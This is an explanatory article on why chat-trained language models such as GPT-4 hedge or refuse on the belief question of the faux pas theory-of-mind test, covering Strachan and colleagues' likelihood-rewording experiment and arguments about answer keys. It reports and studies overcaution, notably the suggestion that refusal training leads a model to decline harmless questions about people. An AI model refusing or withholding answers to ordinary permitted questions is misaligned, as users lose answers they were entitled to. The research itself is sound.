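# Hedging and refusal by preference-trained language models in theory-of-mind tests

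## Theory-of-mind tests, chat training, and the ways a model can fail to answer

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, know, want or feel, and to use this to explain or predict what they do. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) trace the term to 1978 and count dozens of tests since then. Researchers have recently given many of these tests to large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The models often do well, but when asked what a character in a story knew or felt, a chat model sometimes replies that there is not enough information to tell. Graders usually mark that reply as wrong, and researchers disagree about what it shows.

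### The false belief test and the faux pas test

The false belief test asks where a character will look for an object that someone moved in the character's absence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer et al., 2026) uses the story of Maxi, whose chocolate someone moves from the blue cupboard to the green one while he is out. The correct answer is that Maxi will look in the blue cupboard. To give it, the reader has to distinguish where the chocolate is from where Maxi thinks it is. *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models* (Holl-Etten, Schnaderbeck et al., 2026) reports that most children can do this by about age five.

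In the story, Maxi was out of the room and so did not see the move, which leaves little to be unsure about. Strachan and colleagues report full results for three models (OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and Meta's LLaMA2-70B), and all three answered such questions correctly.

The faux pas test requires the reader to infer more. In its faux pas stories, a speaker says something hurtful without knowing or remembering the fact that makes it hurtful. *Faux Pas Recognition Test (Child Version)* (Baron-Cohen, O'Riordan and colleagues, 1999) mixes ten of these short stories with ten control stories that contain no faux pas. In one faux pas story, Jill has moved house and just hung the curtains she bought when her best friend Lisa visits and tells her "those curtains are horrible, I hope you're going to get some new ones". Jill changes the subject to the rest of her bedroom.

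Four questions follow:

1. "In the story did someone say something that they should not have said?" The keyed answer is yes.
2. "What did they say that they should not have said?" The keyed answer is Lisa's remark about the curtains.
3. "What had Jill just bought?" Curtains. This only checks that the child followed the story.
4. "Did Lisa know the curtains were new?" The keyed answer is no.

The fourth is the belief question, which checks whether the child sees the remark as a mistake rather than as malice. Nearly everything that follows depends on this question. Its name in the test's manual is the "false belief question", which is easy to confuse with the other test.

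Nothing in the story states what Lisa knew, so the reader has to infer it from what she said. A best friend who knew that Jill had just bought the curtains would be unlikely to call them horrible to her face, and hoping that Jill will get "new ones" makes most sense if Lisa thinks these are old. This is good evidence, but it depends on assumptions about how friends behave. In one of the control stories, by contrast, Michelle has bought a rug and her friend Samantha says "your new rug is just like my new one", which shows directly that Samantha knew the rug was new.

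Published scores on "the faux pas test" do not all come from the same questions. In the original scoring, a child earns the point for a story only by answering all four questions correctly. Strachan and colleagues used the children's stories but based their main score on the belief question alone. *Faux Pas Recognition Test (Adult Version)* (Stone and Baron-Cohen, 1998), which Holl-Etten and colleagues worked from, has eight questions per story and a rewritten curtains story, in which the belief question is whether Lisa knew who had bought the curtains. A model could do well in one study and badly in another partly because of these differences.

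### From text predictor to chat model

A chatbot's habits of answering come out of several rounds of training, and the first of them has nothing to do with answering questions. Developers collect a huge body of text, often trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and train a model to predict each token from the ones before it. In symbols, training adjusts the model's parameters Θ so as to raise the sum

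Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

where uᵢ is the token at position i and k is the number of earlier tokens that the model takes into account. The result is a base model. Given the curtains story and the belief question, a base model produces a likely continuation, which might be "No" but might also be a fifth question or the start of another story. Researchers can also ignore what it writes and compare the probabilities that it assigns to "No" and "Yes".

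All training after pretraining is called post-training. It usually begins with instruction tuning, which van Duijn and colleagues treat as a form of supervised finetuning. The model trains on instructions paired with good responses, and so learns to respond to a question instead of just continuing the text.

Preference training then tunes the model towards replies that people or a learned scorer rate higher. In the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare replies to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to predict which replies people will prefer. The developers then adjust the chat model so that its replies earn higher scores from the reward model. Direct preference optimization skips the reward model and adjusts the chat model directly from the comparisons. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback,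 another model rates the replies instead of people.

According to Van Duijn and colleagues, developers want this stage to produce socially acceptable answers, less hate speech, fewer hallucinations (statements the model has made up) and closer adherence to instructions. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests.

Two of these aims could affect how a model answers the belief question. Raters who mark down made-up statements might also mark down an unhedged "No, Lisa didn't know", because the story doesn't state it. A model that has learned to decline some questions about people may also decline a harmless one about Lisa. These are guesses about mechanism, and finding out whether either effect is real requires experiments. Developers' documents are of limited help, because commercial laboratories often omit details of their training data from technical reports, and training recipes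 differ between models.

### Five kinds of reply

Replies to the belief question fall into five kinds. The examples are invented, and the last column gives each reply's score under the rule Strachan and colleagues used, in which "no" scores 1 and anything else scores 0.

| Kind of reply | Invented reply to "Did Lisa know the curtains were new?" | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Right | "No. She thought they were old." | 1 |
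| Right, with an uncertainty marker | "No, she probably didn't know." | 1 |
| Hedged | "It isn't clear from this whether Lisa knew." | 0 |
| Refused | "I can't comment on what another person was thinking." | 0 |
| Wrong | "Yes, Lisa knew that Jill had just bought them." | 0 |

A reply is hedged if it doesn't commit to an answer. A reply can contain an uncertainty marker, such as "maybe" or "probably", and still commit, as "She probably didn't know" does. "She may or may not have known" is hedged, even though it mentions the correct answer.

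Studies that count uncertainty markers therefore measure how often a model uses words such as "maybe", not how often it hedges its answer or fails. Holl-Etten and colleagues had two raters judge whether each reply was correct and, separately, whether it contained such a marker. GPT-4 used them in up to 42% of its responses, yet it came close to human accuracy on their faux pas test.

Hedged answers and refusals both leave the grader without a yes or a no. But a hedged answer claims that the story leaves the matter open, which can be disputed, while a refusal makes no claim about the story.

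A right-or-wrong score hides these differences. A model gets a zero whether it thinks Lisa was being deliberately cruel, calls the evidence incomplete, or refuses to discuss the matter. Strachan and colleagues found that the great majority of the GPT models' wrong answers to the belief questions were hedged. A reader who saw only the score could easily suppose that the models thought the speakers had knowingly given offense.

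Theory-of-mind tests gave no credit for non-answers before chatbots existed. Stone and Baron-Cohen note that some patients say "I don't know" when asked why the speaker made the remark, and they give those patients zero. This may be sensible for patients, but it is less clearly so for a system whose developers have trained it to prefer certain kinds of reply.

### Competence and performance

Suppose three models are each tested on fifteen faux pas stories and each answer six of the fifteen belief questions correctly, scoring 40%. On the other nine, model A answers "Yes, she knew", while models B and C answer that it is unclear. Someone reading the replies can distinguish A from the other two. Suppose also that B worked out that the speaker did not know but held back from saying so, while C never worked this out. Neither the scores nor those nine replies would reveal this difference between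 B and C.

Cognitive scientists describe the difference between B and C using the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is what a system can work out, and performance, which is what it does on a test. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines both terms without presupposing a human mind. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success on a task, and competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Each can occur without the other. A student who cheats can perform well without competence, and a student who knows the material can panic in the exam and perform badly.

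When a model does well on a test, researchers readily ask whether it used a shortcut. The faux pas test has an obvious one, because the answer scored as correct on the belief question is "no" in every faux pas story. Without control stories, a model that always says "no" gets full marks. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers seldom ask whether a low score came from something other than a lack of the tested ability. They call such causes "auxiliary factors". In one of their examples, researchers can test grammar by asking a model whether "every child has studied" or "every child have studied" is the better sentence, or by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the two. Comparing probabilities often gives better results, because asking also requires the model to judge sentences explicitly, which is a separate skill.

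*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) reports as its main finding that such demands lower scores most in models with fewer parameters or less training. In the paper, demands count as low when a test measures token probabilities or offers a forced choice. Chat models usually answer the belief question in free text instead, which leaves room for a hedged answer. If post-training instils a habit of caution, that habit would be an auxiliary factor in Millière and Rathkopf's sense.

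The linguist Roni Katzir rejects the distinction between competence and performance for language models. He has argued that a model's behaviour directly reflects its competence, so its failures are failures of competence. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) quotes this objection and responds by treating the probabilities a model assigns to strings of text as its competence, and its replies to prompts as its performance. This works well for a base model but less well for a chat model, because post-training changes the probabilities too. If training has made "It is unclear" a likely reply, that caution also affects the probabilities that were supposed to measure competence separately from it.

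The distinction between having a competence and showing it can also be overused. One can invent an excuse for any failure, and then no test result would count against a model. Someone who says that a model has the competence but fails to show it ought to name the obstacle, remove it, and show that the model then answers correctly.

Whether it matters why a model hedges depends on what it means for a model to "have" theory of mind. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, separate two meanings. People see an action A and infer a mental state M by some computation f, while a model given the same A outputs M′ by some computation f′. On the first meaning, the model has theory of mind if M′ matches M, so a hedged answer is a miss wherever people say "no", whatever the reason for it. On the second, which Hu and colleagues favour, f′ must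 match f, so the reason for the hedge is what matters.

A hedged answer can be read in three main ways. The model may have worked out that Lisa did not know, but caution keeps it from saying so. The answer may instead be reasonable, since the story never states what Lisa knew, in which case the answer key is wrong to accept only "no". Or the model may answer "unclear" because it has not made the inference that people make, which would be a real weakness. Different readings could be right for different models, or for the same model on different stories.

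## The case that caution hides a correct inference

Strachan and colleagues make the fullest argument that a hedged answer can hide a correct inference. They concluded that GPT-4 could infer that the speaker in a faux pas story probably didn't know the relevant fact, but that it failed the belief question because it did not commit to that answer.

The team ran its five tests on GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in April 2023, through the ChatGPT website, and on LLaMA2-70B in October and November. Later models may answer differently. The GPT results are also hard to repeat exactly, because ChatGPT was a closed system that kept changing. A referee raised this problem in the reviews that Nature Human Behaviour published with the article as *Peer Review Information*, and the team responded by adding LLaMA2, whose weights are public.

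### One low score in five tests

GPT-4's faux pas score stands out because the model did so well on the other four tests, which were false belief, hinting, irony and strange stories. Each story in the hinting test ends with an indirect request, and the respondent has to say what the speaker meant and what they wanted the listener to do. In the irony test, the respondent has to judge whether a speaker believed what they said. In the strange stories test, the respondent has to explain why a character says or does something that is not literally true. In one story, Simon, who always lies, tells his brother Jim that a missing ping-pong paddle is under the bed, and the respondent has to explain why Jim will look in the cupboard.

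Each model took each test fifteen times, each time in a new chat so that nothing carried over from earlier sessions. The tests were also taken online by 250 native English speakers, about fifty per test, who typed answers in their own words. The table compares each model's scores on the original items with the human scores.

| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Same (near perfect) | Same (near perfect) | Same (near perfect) |
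| Hinting | Better | No clear difference | Worse |
| Irony | Better | Worse | Worse |
| Strange stories | Better | No clear difference | Worse |
| Faux pas (belief question) | Worse | Worse | Better |

GPT-4 did much worse than people on the faux pas test, with an effect size of 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-3.5's shortfall was 0.72. GPT-4 outperformed people on the other tests of hinting, irony and strange stories, with effect sizes of 0.32, 0.32 and 0.60.

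All of these tests except the irony test were already public, so the stories might have been in the models' training data. Strachan and colleagues therefore wrote new items with the same logic but different content, including five new faux pas stories alongside the ten published ones. GPT-4 did about as well on the new items as on the old. The team considers this a convincing check for the open-ended tests. It is weaker for the false belief and faux pas tests, whose items all share a structure that a model could exploit.

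These results make it hard to attribute the poor faux pas score to a general inability to reason about people. A model that can explain why Jim ignores what Simon tells him can at least give the answers of someone who keeps track of what characters think. The problem seems specific to the faux pas test. LLaMA2-70B's results also suggest this, since it was the weakest model on the other tests but beat the human sample on this one, possibly because of a bias towards saying that people don't know things.

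### What the 349 errors were

Both GPT models identified the speaker's remark as hurtful, and sometimes added details about why, but they answered the belief question incorrectly. In the curtains story, GPT-4 replied that it was "unclear from the story whether Lisa knew the curtains were new".

Strachan and colleagues write that only two responses out of 349 said that the speaker did know. In a reply to a referee, they explain that 349 is the number of answers on the whole task that counted as errors, and that all but the two "yes" answers were noncommittal. The figure must combine GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, because each model answered the belief question only 225 times (fifteen stories in each of fifteen sessions), for a total of 450 answers.

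That leaves about 100 correct answers out of 450. Even if GPT-3.5 had missed all 225 of its questions, GPT-4 would still have missed 124 of its 225, so it was right at most 45% of the time.

A bias towards answering "yes" does not explain GPT-4's errors on the belief question. The referee had sent GPT-4 the test's first question (whether someone in the story said something they should not have) without any story, and allowed only "yes" or "no" as an answer. GPT-4 nearly always answered "yes" in fifteen tries. Such a bias might make a model fail the belief question, where the correct answer is "no", but most of GPT-4's errors would then have been "Yes, she knew", and almost none were.

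According to the same reply, noncommittal answers to this question were "virtually non-existent" in the human sample. So the immediate reason GPT-4 scored lower was that it declined to choose an answer where people chose one.

Other researchers can easily omit that detail when they cite the score. *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) summarises the study as finding that GPT-4 matched or exceeded humans on most tasks but did significantly worse than them at identifying faux pas.

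GPT-4 did not hedge on every story. It got a few of them right every time, and its scores varied much more from story to story on this test than on the other four, so its hedging depended on something in the stories.

### Three explanations for the hedging

Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations. One, the failure of inference hypothesis, is that the models never work out what the speaker knew. Doing so takes information from outside the story. The curtains story, for instance, doesn't state that it is rude to call a friend's new curtains horrible, and a model that could not bring in such norms would have no reason to conclude that Lisa was unaware. Both GPT models recognised the remarks as hurtful, which requires the same norms, so this already counted against the broad form of the hypothesis. A narrower version is still possible, in which the model sees that the remark is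 hurtful but draws no conclusion from this about what Lisa knew.

The Buridan's ass hypothesis is that the models can come up with the right explanation but do not rank it above the others. It is named after the donkey in a philosophical puzzle that starves between two equally attractive bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. Some replies fit this hypothesis, such as one that Strachan and colleagues quote in the supplement to their article, in which the speaker either did not know or "knew and were just expressing an opinion", with no preference between the two. Such replies seem to have been a minority, though, since giving credit to every answer that mentioned the correct option raised the scores only slightly.

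The team favours the hyperconservatism hypothesis, under which the models make the inference and identify ignorance as the most likely explanation, but hedge because they are too cautious about committing to it.

A little notation makes the differences clearer, although the article doesn't use any. Let p be the probability that a model in effect gives to "the speaker did not know" after reading the story, and let t be the probability it requires before it will answer a flat "no". If the model fails to infer, p does not reflect the story in the right way. If it is in the donkey's position, p is close to ½. If it is hyperconservative, p is above ½ but below t:

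½ < p < t

In all three cases the model answers that the story doesn't say. Telling them apart requires a question the model can answer without reaching t.

The team reran the faux pas test with the same fifteen stories but reworded the belief question to ask about likelihood. In one story, the original question was whether Richard remembered that a toy aeroplane was a birthday present from James. The new question was whether it was more likely that he remembered or did not remember. This wording is meant to let anyone who thinks he probably did not remember say so, even if they are too cautious to answer "no" to the original question.

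Each hypothesis makes a different prediction about this version:

- **Failure of inference:** the model will not produce "did not know" as a plausible explanation at all.
- **Buridan's ass:** the model will offer several explanations and treat them as equally plausible.
- **Hyperconservatism:** the model will answer that the speaker more likely did not know.

The prediction for failure of inference needs a correction for guessing. The reworded question contains the words "did not remember", so a model could choose them without having inferred anything, and a model that guessed would be right about half the time. Only a score well above 50% would therefore count against this hypothesis.

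### The result

GPT-4 answered that the speaker more likely did not know in all 225 cases.

If a model recognised the hurtful remark but then answered the likelihood question wrongly or not at all, the researchers planned to ask it for the most likely explanation of why the speaker had made the remark. A correct first answer earned two points and a correct answer after this prompt earned one, but the researchers never had to use the prompt with GPT-4.

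GPT-3.5 also improved greatly. Under the original wording, it scored close to zero on nearly every story. Under the likelihood wording, it answered close to nine in ten items correctly at the first attempt, needed the follow-up on about 3%, and failed to recognise the faux pas on about 9%. Its most common failure was missing that the remark was offensive. In those cases the researchers did not use the follow-up, because the model had nothing to explain.

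The team collected these answers in April and May 2023, within weeks of the original faux pas data, so a change in ChatGPT between the two rounds is unlikely to explain such a large improvement. They gave this version only to models, so there is no human score for comparison.

### From the result to the conclusion

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. When the GPT models missed the belief question, they nearly always hedged. This removes the possibility that they took the speakers to be deliberately unkind, and with it the bias towards "yes".
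2. The likelihood wording keeps the story, and so the evidence about the speaker, exactly as it was. What changes is how sure the model has to be before it can answer. An improvement therefore can't come from better evidence.
3. Under the likelihood wording GPT-4 chose "did not know" every time. This removes the Buridan's ass hypothesis, because a model that ranked the two explanations equally would have said so or split its answers between them. It also removes guessing, and with guessing the plainest version of the failure of inference hypothesis.
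4. GPT-4 was not choosing "did not know" merely out of habit. A model with that habit would also get a perfect score, since "did not know" is right for every story. But when the team wrote new stories in which the speaker's remark implied knowledge, GPT-4's answers shifted towards "knew".
5. So GPT-4 could work out from the story that the speaker probably did not know. What kept it from answering "no" to the original question was reluctance to commit.

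The argument is stronger for GPT-4 than for GPT-3.5, which sometimes failed to recognise the offence, so caution can't explain all of its errors. The argument also uses "inference" broadly. Strachan and colleagues define it as any process of reasoning that gets from premises to a conclusion, and do not claim that the process resembles human thought. Dolan (2024), in *Stunning AI discovery*, quotes Strachan as saying that the study "only measured the performance of humans and LLMs" and cannot support deep conclusions about what goes on inside the machines. The safest conclusion is only that GPT-4 could use the story to pick out the likelier mental state.

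The second step is open to challenge. The likelihood wording lowers the bar for an answer, but it also names both possibilities and prompts the model to weigh them. GPT-4 may have drawn the inference only because of this prompt, in which case it had no inference to withhold under the original wording. At one point, the article's discussion suggests that GPT models may be able to compute such inferences but "do not compute these inferences spontaneously to reduce uncertainty". This differs from the hyperconservatism hypothesis, which holds that the model draws the inference but does not state it.

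As a parallel, the article cites *How Far Are Large Language Models from Agents with Theory-of-Mind?* (Zhou, Madaan and colleagues, 2023), which adapted about 500 false belief stories to ask what to do rather than what a character believed. In one story, Nathan has moved a suit from the cupboard to a basket, but Owen thinks it is still in the cupboard, and both men plan to use it soon. GPT-4 scored 93% on questions about where a character like Owen would look. On questions like which character would benefit most from hearing where the suit was, it scored 50%, compared with 90% for people and 26% for random guessing.

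Caution can't have produced this gap between making an inference and using it, because the models had to pick one of the listed options. Zhou and colleagues traced the gap to the models' difficulty in finding the relevant inference. Scores rose steeply when the researchers added a hint, such as where Owen would look.

The faux pas test does not pose that difficulty. The question "Did Lisa know the curtains were new?" already identifies the relevant mental state, so GPT-4 did not have to work out that Lisa's knowledge mattered. This makes the parallel weaker than the article suggests, and it supports caution as the explanation. If GPT-4 could judge what Lisa probably knew when asked which possibility was likelier, it is hard to see why it could not do so when asked simply whether she knew. It may still have taken the simpler question as asking what the story establishes, which would not mean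 it was unable to infer the rest.

The referee who had raised the bias towards "yes" also objected that if GPT-4 avoids conclusions that go beyond the text, it should fail the hinting test too, because hints also leave the important part unsaid. The researchers replied that the questions differ in form. The model can answer a question about a hint by speculating in its own words, which language models do well, but to answer the belief question it must speculate and then commit to the result.

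This reply has some force, but the irony test counts against it. That test also asked a yes-or-no question about a speaker's state of mind, whether the speaker believed what they had said, and GPT-4 did better than people. Such a question is evidently not enough to make it hedge. Perhaps an ironic remark conflicts so plainly with the facts of its story that p exceeds even a high threshold, while the evidence about Lisa leaves p below it. That would fit with GPT-4's perfect scores on a few of the faux pas stories. Researchers could check by putting the hinting questions in yes-or-no form and seeing whether GPT-4 hedges.

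Even if every step holds, the likelihood test can't establish an "excess of caution". A perfect score means only that GPT-4 favoured "did not know" on every story, however slightly. A model that put p at 0.55 each time could score as well as one that put it at 0.95, and at 0.55 it would be sensible to refuse to say "no". Calling the caution excessive assumes that the stories make the speaker's ignorance close to certain. The human participants evidently treated them that way, and Strachan and colleagues take human answers as their standard.

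### Why people commit

Even if GPT-4 and a human reader both infer that Lisa probably didn't know, only the human says so. The article explains this difference by arguing that people work out what others think in order to decide what to do.

Fiske's *Thinking Is for Doing* traces this idea to William James and describes social understanding as serving social interaction. The article combines it with more recent work on uncertainty by FeldmanHall and Amitai Shenhav. In Brown University's *Researchers outline how humans reduce uncertainty in social situations* (2019), FeldmanHall explains that another person's "motivations, desires or beliefs are hidden", while our own next action depends on how that person responds. People find this uncertainty unpleasant and reduce it in several ways, some nearly automatic and some effortful. One way is to guess what someone knows. Jill has to say something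 to Lisa before she can be sure whether Lisa blundered or meant to be cruel, and what she says depends on which she thinks is true.

Strachan and colleagues argue that brains evolved to settle questions such as whether to approach or avoid, cooperate or defect, and that language models face no such pressure to narrow down the possibilities. GPT-4, for example, did not have to decide how to act toward Lisa. The researchers add that developers had taken measures to stop GPT models from making things up, which could also encourage caution.

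The account can be put in terms of the threshold t. Suppose that a right answer costs nothing, a hedge costs h, and a wrong answer costs a larger amount w. Committing to "no" has an average cost of (1 − p)w, so it is the better choice when

p > 1 − h/w

and the right-hand side is the threshold. If a wrong answer is only twice as bad as a hedge, it pays to commit at anything above 50%. If a wrong answer is ten times as bad, it pays only above 90%. For someone who has to act, hedging is expensive and the threshold is low. For a system that loses little by hedging and a lot by stating something unsupported, the threshold is high. Two readers could then agree completely about Lisa and still answer differently.

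This is too simple as an account of people. In *Social uncertainty is heterogeneous and sometimes valuable*, Kappes, Nussberger and colleagues (2019) replied to FeldmanHall and Shenhav that people sometimes prefer not to know. For example, many people who are unsure how a selfish choice will affect others choose not to find out, even when finding out is free, because this lets them go on thinking well of themselves. People may also stay unsure about the character of someone who has behaved badly, which can save a relationship if the first bad impression turns out to be wrong. The second case resembles the faux pas stories, but in those stories the charitable answer is also the one scored as correct. "She didn't know" excuses Lisa, so a reader who wants to think well of her has a reason to commit to that answer.

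None of the experiments tested this explanation. The human participants were paid £12 an hour to answer questions at a computer, and they had no more need to act on their opinion of Lisa than GPT-4 did. The explanation holds only if they brought a habit from everyday life into the survey. They may instead have understood "Did Lisa know?" as a request for their best judgement, as people usually do when asked about a story.

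## The case that "not enough information" is a defensible answer

People may hear "Did Lisa know?" as a request for their best judgement, while GPT-4 treats it as a question about what the story establishes. The answer key matches the first reading, but one of the article's referees thought GPT-4's response had some merit.

### The apple pie story

The manuscript that the referees first saw used a different story to illustrate the faux pas test. *What Do You Have in Mind?*, a review of theory-of-mind measures, describes a version in which Kim has made an apple pie for her uncle Tom. As she carries it out to him, he says he loves pies, except apple ones. The belief question is whether Uncle Tom knew the pie was apple, and the answer scored as correct is no.

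In the reviews that Nature Human Behaviour published, the first referee, an expert on GPT models, doubted that the story shows whether Tom knew what kind of pie it was. He may have known, and assumed that his family knew he disliked apple, when they had forgotten. The same thing had happened to someone close to the referee, with a banana cake, and the baker took offence while admitting the mistake. The referee acknowledged that this might be "a problem with this reviewer's own theory of mind", but called it "highly questionable" to rely on a test that penalises a non-committal answer.

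The referee's version is still a faux pas because Tom says something hurtful, means no harm and holds a mistaken belief. But his mistake is about what his family remembers, not what is in the pie. A reader could therefore understand the situation and still not answer "no".

Strachan and colleagues replied that intuitions vary between people, particularly when a story resembles something they have lived through. Human accuracy on the apple pie story was 78.40% (about 40 of 51 participants), the second-lowest score on any item. In the article, the team replaced that story with the curtains story, on which accuracy was 92.16% (about 47 of 51).

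People almost never gave non-committal answers, so most of the eleven or so participants who missed the apple pie question must have said that Tom did know. This supports the referee's claim that sensible readers can doubt the keyed answer. It gives less support to GPT-4's hedging, because these participants chose the other answer rather than calling the matter unclear.

### What the two wordings ask

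Compare three statements about the curtains story:

- Lisa did not know that the curtains were new.
- The story does not establish whether Lisa knew.
- It is more likely that Lisa did not know than that she knew.

If p is again the probability that she did not know, the second and third statements are both true whenever p is above ½ but short of certainty. So GPT-4 did not contradict itself when it hedged on the original question and then chose "did not know" every time under the likelihood wording. Similarly, a juror can think a defendant probably did it and still vote to acquit.

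The GPT models' replies fit this reading. Strachan and colleagues report in their supplement that the models often explained their uncertainty by pointing out, correctly, that the story did not directly mention the answer. In the article, they concede that passing the test "requires committing to an explanation that lacks full evidence".

People also read some of the test's questions in ways its designers had not intended. In one story, Alice says "I'm sorry about your story" to Emma, who has not yet heard that she lost a competition. The question is whether Alice realised that Emma hadn't heard the results. The intended answer is no, but Alice could well have realised it a moment later, when Emma asked what she meant. Some people and some models answered yes for that reason, and the researchers accepted this.

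They made a similar allowance for the test's opening question, whether anyone said something they should not have said. A sizeable minority of people answered no, for reasons such as "he didn't say anything wrong because he didn't know". The researchers concluded that these people had taken the question to be about blame, since they could usually point out the offensive remark when asked. Refusing the same allowance for GPT-4's reading of "Did Lisa know?" would be inconsistent.

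Making a question more precise can remove a lot of disagreement. In *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (2023), annotators judged how one sentence bears on the truth of another when one of them was ambiguous. Their agreement was 0.12 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it rose to 0.67 once the researchers spelled out which meaning they intended. On average, 93.7% of the annotators accepted every genuine reading as plausible, so they could see the other meanings too. The likelihood wording similarly makes the belief question more precise, but the parallel is loose because "Did Lisa know?" has only one literal meaning, and the doubt is about how much evidence an answer needs.

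### The same inference with two different answers

A worked example shows how the inference and the decision to commit can come apart. Suppose that, before Lisa speaks, she is as likely to know about the curtains as not. Suppose also that someone who didn't know would be ten times as likely to make her remark as someone who did. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by this ratio, giving odds of 10 to 1 that she did not know, so

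p = 10/11 ≈ 0.91

Now let a right answer earn 1 point, a hedge earn 0 and an error cost c points. Answering "no" earns p − (1 − p)c on average, which is better than hedging when

p > c/(1 + c)

This is the threshold from the previous section with a different scale for the costs. At p = 10/11 it gives the following results.

| Cost of an error (c) | Threshold for answering | Average score for "no" | Better reply |
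|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.91 | "No" |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.82 | "No" |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.09 | "No" |
| 19 | 0.95 | −0.82 | Hedge |

A model that treats an error as a 9-point loss answers "no", and one that treats it as a 19-point loss hedges, though both have reached the same conclusion about Lisa. If asked whether she more likely knew or did not know, both would answer that she did not.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) applies the same rule to test design. Examiners who want answers only from respondents who are more than 90% confident should deduct 9 points for an error and say so in the instructions. The paper also proves that abstaining is never the best choice when a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for everything else. The faux pas test is scored this way, so a respondent who cared only about the score would never hedge. But the test's questions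 don't mention scoring, so a respondent has to guess how much an error matters.

The numbers in the example are invented, and the verdict depends on them. With even prior odds, the rule reduces to answering "no" when the ratio is larger than c. If the remark were fifty times likelier from someone who didn't know, p would be 0.98, and hedging would not be justified even at c = 19. But Lisa is Jill's best friend and might well have heard about the curtains already. If the prior odds were 3 to 1 that she knew, the ratio of ten would make p only 0.77, and hedging would be better at c = 9. The referee's objection to the apple pie story is in effect that the ratio there is small, because a man who knew about the pie could easily have made the same remark.

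A defender of the hedge can accept everything Strachan and colleagues say about the model's inference and disagree only about how heavily errors should be penalized.

### How far people agree

The usual defence of the answer key is that most people give the keyed answer. According to *Understanding individual differences in theory of mind via representation of minds*, theory-of-mind test authors typically decide the correct inference by "rational consensus". *Inferential Emotion Tracking reveals impaired context-based emotion processing* recounts that the Eyes Test, which asks what mental state a photographed pair of eyes expresses, counted a word as correct if five of eight judges chose it. Even the keyed answer to the apple pie story easily meets that threshold.

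People often disagree with published answer keys. In *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) gave 117 people samples from nine benchmarks of social and common-sense reasoning. On average, people agreed with the key 69.7% of the time. Agreement was 82% for BigToM, a two-option test about characters' beliefs and actions, and 53% for a set of deliberately ambiguous social stories with four options. People answered by moving sliders, and many of their ratings fell well short of either end, which a yes-or-no format would not record. They were often confident in these middling ratings, which suggests that they were not simply confused.

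Agreement also depends on the evidence in the story. Cho, Kamkar and Hosseini-Kamkar (2022) tested this with 56 students in *Reasoning about mental states under uncertainty*. In one story, Lewis lives with Clara, who plays the piano, and the preset answers assumed that he likes her playing. Students gave the preset answers 82% of the time when six sentences about a character's behaviour supported them, 75% when two supported them and four were irrelevant, and 53% when three supported them and three suggested the opposite (for instance, that Lewis wore earplugs). Guessing would have matched the preset answers about 43% of the time. Cho and colleagues stress that these answers are not objectively true. The students had to choose "true" or "false", or pick an emotion from a list, so the experiment can't show how many would have preferred to say they couldn't tell.

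Some answer keys are better supported. For *Jev-ToM* (2026), three people judged each of 249 theory-of-mind questions. A majority agreed on an answer for 219 of them, and that answer always matched the key. However, the researchers checked only questions that had earlier received correct answers, which probably excluded some of the harder ones.

These percentages don't measure how sure any one person is. Ying and colleagues give the example of The Dress, a photograph that some people see as one pair of colours and others see as another. The combined answers look uncertain, but each viewer is quite sure. The apple pie story may be similar, with most people sure that Tom didn't know and a few sure that he did.

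Near-unanimity can mislead in the opposite direction. If everyone thought it 70% likely that Lisa did not know, and was willing to answer at anything above 50%, everyone would say "no". People do seem willing to answer on little evidence. Strachan and colleagues also wrote neutral stories, in which the speaker's remark gives no clue about what the speaker knew. In one, Sophie arrives at work, where Jeremy has parked his new bright green car out front, and says that her alarm clock broke. The question is whether it is more likely that she knew or didn't know that the car was his.

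People said they were unsure in only 28 of 303 answers to such questions, whereas GPT-4 gave that answer far more often. People may have relied on sensible assumptions about what colleagues know, and the likelihood wording encourages guessing. But when people commit this readily, their lack of hedging alone doesn't show that the faux pas stories leave no room for doubt.

A better check on the defence is whether GPT-4 hedged more on the stories that divided people more. If it was responding to real ambiguity, it should have hedged more on the apple pie story than on the curtains story, for example. The supplement reports "no systematic patterns" of people and models failing on the same items. That remark isn't decisive, because it covers all five tests and comes without a separate figure for faux pas. But it counts against the idea that GPT-4 had noticed which stories were ambiguous. So does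 the article's own example of a hedge, which comes from a story on which 92% of people agreed with the key.

*Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2023) leaves the same gap when it attributes some models' refusals to possible ambiguity in its datasets. Supporting that explanation would require evidence that the ambiguous items were the ones the models refused to answer.

Hedging is still arguably acceptable on every story, because no faux pas story states what the speaker knew. But GPT-4 did not hedge consistently, since it answered a few stories correctly every time.

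### What someone asking about a story wants

The main objection to the defence is that in ordinary conversation, someone who asks about a character usually wants the most likely reading, and a four-sentence story offers no further evidence to wait for. The GPT models followed this convention elsewhere in the same test. They answered that Lisa, in the curtains story, said something she should not have said, although the story does not state this.

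The convention has exceptions. Some reading exercises offer "not given" as an answer and mark it right when the passage neither states nor contradicts a claim. Under those rules, "It is unclear from the story" would be the correct reply to the belief question, and "no" would be wrong. A respondent has to work out from the setting which rules apply. Nearly all the human participants assumed the usual convention did.

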